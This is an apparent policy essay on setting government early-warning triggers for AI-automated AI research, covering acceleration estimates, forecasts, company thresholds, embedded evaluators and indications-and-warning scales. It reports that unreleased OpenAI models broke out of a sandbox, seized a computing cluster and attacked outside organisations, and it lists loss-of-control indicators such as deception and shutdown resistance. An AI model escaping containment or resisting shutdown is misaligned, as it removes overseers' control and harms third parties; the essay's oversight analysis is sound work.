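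The size of the fourth step depends on how long the acceleration has lasted. If software efficiency normally triples each year, six months at 2.5 times that pace would leave it 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, labour would then have to increase by a further factor of 2.3 to maintain the pace, raising the uplift from 6 to 14. Cotra's tenfold figure is consistent with this kind of calculation, but so is a figure half or twice as large.

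Cotra notes that the calculated figure agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models give them an uplift of about 12. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, since the calculation could have fit almost any number from 3 to 25. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their actual uplift would be about 8.

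The most important claim for warning time is that the acceleration could compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year. But under Cotra's assumptions about labour and experiments, and with software and computing contributing equally to progress, a tenfold uplift makes overall progress only about twice as fast, a twentyfold uplift 2.7 times and a hundredfold uplift 5.5 times. These speedups would be smaller if new ideas became harder to find. Uplift would therefore have to grow very quickly to produce runaway progress.

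The staff reports don't clearly show the loop getting stronger. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold uplift in March with Mythos Preview, which outside analysts placed at about 161 on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. If uplift tripled over those 13 points, from fourfold to twelvefold, each point added about 9 percent, the same as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. The internal models behind the twelvefold figure may have scored higher than Fable 5.2, in which case each point added less. Two informal estimates, probably based on different questions, aren't enough to establish a trend, and the 15 percent threshold is itself in doubt.

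### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes some of the most closely watched AI timelines. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the group's *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (April 2025) estimated that it would take about a year to get from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence. The estimate had wide margins of error and assumed no growth in the computing power used for training. Davidson and Houlden considered this fast, though their own model gave roughly a 20 percent chance of an even faster takeoff.

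The group has changed its dates several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029 if that pace continued. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and were somewhat more confident.

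Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

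The forecasters changed their forecast mainly because of METR's assessment, which implied an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They had not expected this, so the revision was reasonable, but the forecast now depends heavily on a single company's data, most of which they can't see. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.3 than to 2, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

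Other forecasters have been more cautious. In a panel that METR reported on in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 percent. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic suggests that those probabilities were too low, although it covers one company and uses a different measure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

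Such disagreements last partly because the same evidence can fit opposing views. At a workshop CSET held in July 2025, some participants took the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck can accept that AI writes nearly all of a company's code and still expect little acceleration. Likewise, modest acceleration today need not change the mind of someone who expects a takeoff within months because they think r is well above 1.

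CSET nonetheless concluded that better data would help, since the public evidence consisted mostly of whatever companies chose to release. Cunningham and colleagues have since named what they most want companies to publish: how fast software efficiency is growing inside the company, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also suggest an easy way to test whether chips are the bottleneck, which is for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with twice as much of both.

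## Setting a threshold that leaves time to act

A trigger is useful only if the warning time is longer than the response lead time. The warning time runs from when AI reaches the trigger to when the danger arrives. The response lead time is how long a government needs to detect the signal, decide what to do and carry it out. Estimates of takeoff range from months to more than a decade, so nobody knows how much warning a trigger for AI research automation would give. But simple arithmetic can show which assumptions a trigger depends on and how easily a comfortable margin between the two times can disappear.

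### From 16 hours to a work-month

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, is a convenient example because it has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. Here, the alarm is set at a horizon of 16 hours, and the danger is assumed to begin at 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. A horizon that long is a reason to worry because an agent that could do a month's work unaided might be able to take a research project from idea to result, but no experiment ties a particular danger to it.

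warning time = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ alarm level)

The danger level is 10.4 times the alarm level, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times. At 129 days per doubling, the current estimate of the trend since 2023, that takes about 436 days. If the doubling time halves as soon as the alarm sounds, it takes 218 days.

The government then has to subtract its own delays. Here it needs 113 days to confirm the signal, 60 to decide and 180 to carry out the decision. The 113 days is how long one verdict on an AI company's models took in 2026, but the other two numbers are guesses.

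| Days | Doubling time stays at 129 days | Doubling time halves after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 436 | 218 |
| Confirming the signal | −113 | −113 |
| Deciding | −60 | −60 |
| Carrying out the decision | −180 | −180 |
| Time to spare | 83 | −135 |

In the faster case, the response takes effect four and a half months after the danger arrives. Planners should take that case seriously because the alarm is meant to detect AI speeding up AI research, and if the alarm is correct, the doubling time should shrink. A government gets the full 436 days only if the old trend continues, in which case it needs the warning least.

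The same formula can be used to find the threshold for a given lead time. To leave 353 days, the threshold could be as high as a 25-hour horizon at the old rate, but it would have to be under four hours at the faster rate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was already 4.9 hours.

The assumed danger level matters about as much as the lead time. If Cotra is right that agents able to do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, the danger could begin at 80 hours, and the warning time falls to 300 days at the old rate and 150 at the faster one. If the danger begins only at a work-year of 2,000 hours, the warning time is 899 days at the old rate and 449 at the faster one.

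Measurement error can also eliminate the margin. ErnestScribbler found that measured horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which equals 1.2 doublings, or 155 days in either direction. An error of that size in the wrong direction would turn the 83 spare days into a shortfall even without acceleration. Watching only public models reduces the margin further. When the best public model had a horizon of about 12 hours, METR thought the best internal models had probably reached 16 hours, a difference of at least 54 days.

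An alarm set at 16 hours would have gone off in April 2026, when METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. From then, the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-June 2027 at the old rate, or in mid-November 2026 at the faster one. Nobody can check the earlier date directly, because METR doesn't give precise estimates for horizons this long. Some evidence against the most alarming interpretation comes from METR (2026), which examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

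### The price of a false alarm

An alarm at four hours would have left plenty of time, but it would also have sounded in many futures where nothing dramatic followed. Whether that matters depends on what the government does when it hears the alarm. Acting makes sense when

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss that acting would prevent if it is real, and C is the cost of acting. L is usually smaller than the total loss from the danger, because few responses would prevent all of it. L also shrinks the longer the response is delayed. A response that takes effect after the danger has arrived may prevent none of the loss, in which case it isn't worth making even if C is small.

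Even a fairly good signal produces many false alarms when the danger is unlikely to begin with. If 100 out of 1,000 situations are dangerous, the probability of danger before any signal is 10 percent. A signal that appears in 80 percent of the dangerous situations and 20 percent of the harmless ones will appear 80 times when there is danger and 180 times when there isn't. The probability of danger after the signal is therefore 80 in 260, or about 31 percent.

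More than two thirds of these alarms are false, but the signal still changes what a government should do. A measure that costs a fifth of the loss it would avoid becomes worth taking when the probability rises from 10 to 31 percent, while one that costs half the loss is still too expensive. If somebody is looking for the signal and it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 20 in 740, or 2.7 percent.

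The answer depends heavily on people's initial estimates. An official who thought there was a 1 percent chance that the danger was real would move to only 4 percent after the same signal, while one who began at 50 percent would move to 80 percent. The two could disagree about what to do even if they fully agreed about the quality of the evidence.

More signals help if they are independent. A second signal of the same quality would raise the probability from 31 to 64 percent, and a third would raise it to 88 percent. But signals about AI research tend to overlap. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic and the company's own estimate use much of the same internal data, so their agreement raises the probability much less than a second independent signal would.

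Even when the possible loss is enormous, as it would be if people lost control of AI, the rule does not justify every action at any probability, because more drastic actions can do more harm. Sabotage that starts a war between nuclear powers could do as much damage as the danger it was supposed to prevent. An argument for such an attack that requires no evidence would also have justified attacking years ago.

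### Cheap steps first

The same rule supports using several triggers rather than one, because different responses become worthwhile at different probabilities. This table illustrates the point with invented numbers, giving costs and losses in the same arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief officials and ask companies for their records | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
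| Hire a crisis staff and tighten security at laboratories | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Limit the speed of automated research at home | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| Sabotage a rival's laboratories | 60 | 75 | 80% |

A government that starts at 10 percent should do the first of these immediately and is on the borderline for the second. The signal in the example is just enough to justify the third, while sabotage would require three independent signals.

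Steps that are easy to reverse also do less harm if the alarm is false. A government can send a crisis staff back to other work, but it can't undo an attack. Some early steps also produce better evidence for later ones. Company records might move the probability from 31 percent to 5 or to 70, and either result would be useful to know before considering a more drastic response.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies similar reasoning to companies' if-then commitments. In such a commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky calls that capability a tripwire. Tripwires are for safeguards that are expensive or take a long time to prepare. If a cheap, quick measure can remove a risk, the company doesn't need a tripwire, because it can take the measure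 as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.

The weakness of graded triggers is that they take time to confirm. If the government confirmed each of four triggers before looking for the next, and each confirmation took 113 days, confirmation alone would take 452 days, longer than the entire warning time of 436 days in the slower case. So legislators would have to authorise some later steps in advance, and officials would have to begin slow preparations before the trigger for using them is met.

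Officials may also get used to alarms and treat the third trigger as routine after two have passed without visible harm. Writing down in advance what each trigger means would reduce this problem, but only if officials take the document seriously.

### Thresholds that companies have set

AI companies have more experience than governments with triggers for automated research. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fairly detailed if-then frameworks, but according to Karnofsky, none had explained how it chose its tripwires. Karnofsky proposed basing tripwires on dangers that are plausible, possible relatively soon, require difficult safeguards, and are large enough to pose, for example, a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage. Each tripwire should also be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests.

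One of Karnofsky's six tripwires was the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. He did not include the automation of research in other fields.

Anthropic's current threshold measures the pace of progress instead of testing what a model can do. As Cotra describes the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
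2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the lower level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The higher level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months in which each generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI substantially accelerating AI progress and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms.

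A company can test whether a model meets a capability threshold before putting it to work, but the test may not predict well how the model will perform in real research. A threshold for pace relies on what happened in the laboratory, but a change of pace takes time to detect. Even with a new internal score every two weeks, it would take about 14 weeks to distinguish a doubling of the pace from noise.

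Under OpenAI's fivefold condition, such a delay could use up all the warning time. If time horizons grew five times as fast as they do now, the 3.4 doublings between the alarm and the assumed danger would take 87 days, less than the three months a company might spend confirming the new pace. The framework's other condition, a superhuman AI scientist, could in principle give an earlier signal, but no one knows how to test for it.

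The condition about causes is necessary because progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. For example, the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index more than doubled when the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A trigger based only on a doubling of the pace would have gone off then, although the likely cause was a new training method. But attributing a change to AI is the hardest part of any such assessment. Anthropic required only that the attribution be plausible, which made the condition easier to meet and suits an early warning.

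None of these measures of pace directly shows whether people remain in charge. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy nonprofit, Jackson addresses that problem by asking where ordinary AI development ends and recursive self-improvement begins, and which set-ups need tighter safeguards. A laboratory where thousands of agents follow researchers' instructions might double its pace while people still choose every experiment. A laboratory that lets an AI system design and train its successor with nobody checking the work could be more dangerous, even if it progresses no faster than before.

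A government might want a separate trigger based on what AI may do without human approval, such as starting a large training run or changing the training of a future model. Officials could look up a company's rules on this far more easily than they could estimate how much AI is speeding up its research. But people can approve work they no longer understand, and the approval record would look the same either way.

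### How Anthropic's threshold fared in 2026

Anthropic's threshold had its first serious test between July and November 2026. In mid-August the company published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the models it had on 15 July, including unreleased ones. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold.

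Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It judged the model well below the company's human researchers and described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

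Four accounts of whether Anthropic had met the threshold then appeared within about a week. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra read METR's companion assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

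On 10 November, Anthropic amended its prospectus again. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new text, which says the company had determined that "we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR published its verdict 113 days after 15 July, the date it concerned. That is almost nine tenths of a doubling time of 129 days. At that rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon in July would have had a successor with a horizon of about 29 hours by publication, or 54 hours if progress were twice as fast. METR began work at Anthropic four weeks after 15 July, spent 78 days on the investigation and published a week after it ended, so the delay doesn't mean it worked slowly. Faster publication could have saved only a few days, while an evaluator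 already working inside the company could have started a month earlier.

The evaluation of a single model was quicker but also out of date when it appeared. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. By then METR was referring readers to its newer assessment for a broader view.

### What counts as twice as fast

Some of the apparent disagreement came from how each source worded the baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. SiliconANGLE quoted a comparison with "pre-AI-acceleration rates". The policy itself refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

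These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a company gained 10 points a year on a capabilities index before AI helped much and gains 20 now. It has also hired more people, so it would now gain 12 points a year without AI. Its progress is twice as fast as the old rate, but only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the company had once kept up 13 points a year for six months, the first comparison would also depend on whether six months counts as sustained. If it does, the first comparison falls to about 1.5.

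The words "observe or expect" are just as important, because a threshold that includes expected progress can give more notice than one that requires observed results. Zinner points out that the Mythos 5.2 system card and the prospectus can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The prospectus is closer to what a government's early warning should cover. But including expected progress makes the threshold depend on forecasts that outsiders may not be able to check.

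Even a perfectly defined threshold of a twofold acceleration would have been more precise than the evidence allowed. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so the evidence could not distinguish 1.97 from 2. A better trigger would specify a probability, such as a 30 percent chance that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Given the doubts in the private August report, that trigger might well have been met three months before the company's determination. A probability can also be weighed directly against costs, since a 30 percent trigger suits responses that cost less than 30 percent of the loss they would avoid.

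Anthropic also changed the threshold shortly before applying it. Its August report lists the new definition among the changes since the last report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that more specific wording replaced simpler statements. More detail is an improvement in principle, and a company should correct a bad definition. But to judge whether the danger has grown, readers then have to separate changes in the models from changes in the rule. A government could avoid this by requiring companies to report against both the old and new definitions for the first year after a change.

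### Companies marking their own work

A company that assesses itself has reasons to judge itself leniently. Mowshowitz argues that laboratories would change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seemed harmless. The July models partly fit that description, since METR thought they posed little risk. But Anthropic let METR examine private evidence, accepted the publication of an unwelcome conclusion, and declared less than a week later that it had met the threshold.

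Anthropic had conflicting incentives. Chan and Huamani reported that it was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Fast progress might attract investors, but a crossed safety threshold might worry them. A company can face lawsuits for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, which may help explain why the filings were blunter than the public risk report. The company's clearest statement was in the filings, so a reader who followed only the safety documents would have missed it.

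Mistakes, as well as motives, can affect a company's risk assessment. METR's May review of the previous risk report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The survey covered only 16 employees, so each answer made up about 6 percent of the total. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

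In that case, the company reached a sound conclusion on inadequate evidence, which is tolerable when the true risk is far below the threshold. Close to the threshold, the same evidence would not have been enough to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a government would need an outside evaluator before relying on the result.

### When every model passes the test

Anthropic fell back on a survey of 16 people because its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, scoring too high for the tests to measure the limits of their abilities. Benzinga reported that most of the company's concrete, task-based tests had begun to saturate by August. An easy test can show that a weak model is safe, but it can't show whether a model that passes is safe or dangerous.

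The 16-hour alarm in the example has the same defect. METR has few tasks that long and calls measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful", as The Decoder reported. A government that chose 16 hours because it was the highest number on the chart would have set its alarm where measurements become unreliable. An eight-hour alarm would have been easier to measure and would have given another 129 days of warning at the old rate, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

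Karnofsky proposed using limit evals to prepare for saturation. These are the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a limit eval might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Evaluators can then design cheaper tests of skills that the task requires. A model that fails one of these cheaper tests probably can't pass the limit eval, so nobody has to run the limit eval until models start to pass the cheaper tests.

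For AI research, a limit eval might give a model a laboratory's computing power for a few months and ask it to produce a better successor without help. That would measure the right thing, but it would be very expensive, use up much of the warning time, and come close to starting the process it was meant to warn of. Smaller versions, such as having the model train a small language model on a fixed budget, are safer but leave out much of the judgement that large projects need.

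A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled test doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But there would be no practical way to find out, so Karnofsky argues that the company should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. Governments could apply a milder version of this rule to ordinary tests. When the best models saturate a test, officials would treat that as a first trigger, which obliges the company to open its records and pay for harder tests. Many of these triggers would be false alarms, since models often saturate tests without becoming dangerous, but a government could tolerate them because the obligations are so limited.

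## Getting the evidence to the people who decide

A trigger is useful only if someone with the authority to act learns that AI has reached it. The best evidence of automated AI research is inside a few companies, which use new models in their own work before releasing them and have commercial reasons to keep the details secret. As Chan and Huamani point out, most of what outsiders know about AI and its risks comes from the companies.

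Even legislators who know the evidence exists can have trouble getting it. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote for the company that the redacted material could accelerate other AI developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

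### From the laboratory to the president

Suppose a company's internal models start to improve three times as fast as before. The news has to pass through four stages before it reaches the president of the United States:

1. Someone at the company measures the change and recognises that AI may be the cause. Staff might credit a new training method instead, or be too busy to check.
2. The company or an outside evaluator reports it. The evaluator may not have permission to look at the relevant data, or the company may redact the finding.
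3. A government agency receives the report and has people who can judge it.
4. A senior official takes it to the president, who may also hear from advisers with a more reassuring explanation.

If each of the four stages works 80 percent of the time, the warning reaches the president only 41 percent of the time. If each stage also takes three weeks, the warning takes 12 weeks to arrive. That is about two thirds of the 129 days in which AI time horizons have recently doubled.

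A second route helps if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If an employee can also go directly to a senior official, and this works 40 percent of the time, the chance that at least one warning arrives rises from 41 to about 65 percent.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

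Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But the company had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material, so officials at least know there is something to ask for. However, METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

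Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

OpenAI made similar agreements in mid-November with four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A two-month delay might not matter much for an ordinary audit, but it would matter more for a warning about automated research. In that time, time horizons would go through almost half a doubling at the recent pace, and almost a full doubling at twice that pace.

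Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

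The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, but it is there by invitation, whereas a bank supervisor works for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. An invited evaluator can pass on a warning while the company cooperates, but a government also needs a way to get warnings when the company doesn't cooperate.

### What governments can see

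The US government's main channel for getting evidence depends on companies volunteering. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic the same month.

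Government access to a model 30 days before its release can still come too late to warn of automated research. If a company uses the model internally for four months before releasing it, the government first sees it after three. If the company never releases the model, because it is too dangerous or more valuable as an in-house researcher, the government never gets this access. Officials would also need the company's internal records to judge how fast its research is moving, because testing one model doesn't show that.

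Outsiders can't easily check how well the framework works. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding information about it in early November. Some secrecy makes sense, since test results could help attackers. But without basic facts, such as which companies take part and how early they give access, Congress can't tell whether the framework would get a warning to decision-makers.

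Voluntary access can also lapse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. By 3 December, a minister had assured MPs in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the AI Security Institute continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment. That may be true in general, but it doesn't guarantee that the institute will see the next model.

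The European Union has stronger powers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its powers over internal research are less clear. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers the tests in which AI agents escaped and hacked other systems. If they are right, the exemption might also cover much of the work that shows whether AI is speeding up research.

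Legislators could try to force companies to hand over documents. A US congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and Byrne's committee can formally order a company to produce papers, though Parliament has little means of enforcing such an order on a foreign company. A subpoena is better suited to an investigation than to early warning, because the committee has to know what to ask for, the company can contest the demand for months, and the company may never have made the measurement the committee needs.

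### How indications and warning works

Intelligence agencies had a similar problem during the Cold War, when they had to recognise preparations for an attack from incomplete evidence. Their method, called indications and warning, starts by defining the threat and listing what would probably happen before it. Each item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. If the threat is an invasion, an indicator might be the opening of field hospitals near the border, and a satellite photograph of one would be an indication.

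Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method for the Institute for Security and Technology. Their threat is an AI system that departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They list seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Their warning scale has six levels:

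| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed control, with harm at large scale |

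They take no position on the current level. They admit that systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4 and that AI can act faster than people can respond.

The scale needs changes before it can be used to warn of automated research. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention recursive self-improvement only as a future form of "drift", which unlogged changes to a model might reveal. But a company could automate its research deliberately and log every change, leaving no unlogged changes to find. The scale also depends on whether an incident happened in testing or in real use, and a model that works inside a laboratory every day fits neither category neatly. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside organisations. This incident could be rated Level 1 because of where it started, or much higher because of what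 the models did.

The scale also doesn't specify whom to tell at each level. That matters because the institute's two crisis exercises showed that policymakers knew little about what losing control of AI could involve, and an official who doesn't understand a warning may not pass it on.

### Three indicators of automated research

A version for research automation could define the threat as AI speeding up a company's research so much that dangerous capabilities arrive before the government is ready for them. Three indicators could get these ratings on the evidence of early December 2026:

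| Indicator | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double much faster than every 129 days | METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models | Unknown |
| AI makes a company's models improve at least 1.5 times as fast | METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7, with wide uncertainty | Probable |
| Successive models stay above the old capability trend | Claude Fable 5.2 was six points above the trend, but more models are needed to confirm a new slope | Possible |

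Officials shouldn't treat "unknown" as "no". Analysts also shouldn't count the second and third indicators as fully independent, because both rely at least partly on capabilities indexes.

The next step is to decide in advance who must hear about each combination of ratings. The details below are only an illustration:

| Level | Evidence | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One indicator possible | Analysts in the responsible agencies | Two weeks |
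| 2 | One indicator probable | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence | Three days |
| 3 | Two indicators probable, based on separate data | National Security Adviser, who briefs the president | One day |
| 4 | Progress several times faster than before, or AI training its successors with nobody checking | President and congressional leaders | Same day |

The December evidence would be at Level 2. The notice should go out automatically, because an analyst who has to decide whether to bother a cabinet secretary may wait for better data. A false alarm at this level leads only to a meeting and a request for company records. Each notice should also include the strongest alternative explanation, so that a probable acceleration isn't described as a certain takeoff by the time the report reaches the president.

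Evidence about Chinese laboratories would have to come mostly from spying. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that the National Security Agency, CIA and FBI set up a joint organisation to follow Chinese technology and produce this kind of warning. Its analysts would rely on intercepted messages and human sources, with no evaluators embedded in the laboratories, so their ratings would probably be less certain than those for American companies.

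### Publishing evidence without helping rivals

IFP wants companies to publish much more about automated research, including the gap between their internal and public models, how often people review AI's work, how companies divide their computing among activities, and how much each factor contributes to progress. It considers the companies' worries about confidentiality manageable. It argues that most leading developers in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends, and that the public interest in company figures outweighs the commercial harm. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

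Companies used to publish more. OpenAI gave a detailed account of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google did the same in 2022 for its results on how performance depends on computing power, data and model design. That doesn't show the same openness would be harmless today, because the models are more valuable and the competition is fiercer.

If a company says only that its models are improving 1.97 times as fast as before, rivals learn that such progress is possible, but not how to achieve it. If it also publishes a breakdown showing that most of the gain came from one stage of training, they learn where to look for similar gains. But governments need that kind of breakdown to judge whether AI caused the acceleration, so the companies' argument against publication is strongest for some of the most useful evidence.

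The case against publication is a much weaker reason to refuse confidential disclosure. Byrne made this point in the second request to Anthropic, noting that material unsuitable for publication could still be shown privately to a committee. The remaining danger is a leak or theft. In its August 2026 security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believed that they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. A government could reduce the risk by sending cleared officials to read the evidence at the company instead of taking copies.

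Confidential disclosure solves only part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for outsiders to rely on private verdicts. There is no settled way to measure the danger, so evaluators have no agreed standard to check a company against. Researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and develop better standards. They also need to see the evidence on automated research, because estimates of acceleration depend heavily on the method of analysis.

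A workable compromise would give officials the full evidence immediately and give the public the results, their uncertainty and the methods of analysis. Companies could publish the sensitive technical details later, once rivals had less to gain from them. Officials could check the most important claims immediately, but researchers would have to wait for the technical details.

### Reporting laws, public staff and whistleblowers

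IFP wants Congress to require AI companies to disclose information about their risk management, serious incidents and the principles they train their models to follow. It doesn't recommend forcing them to publish their research metrics. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP says neither law would have forced OpenAI to disclose the July break-out.

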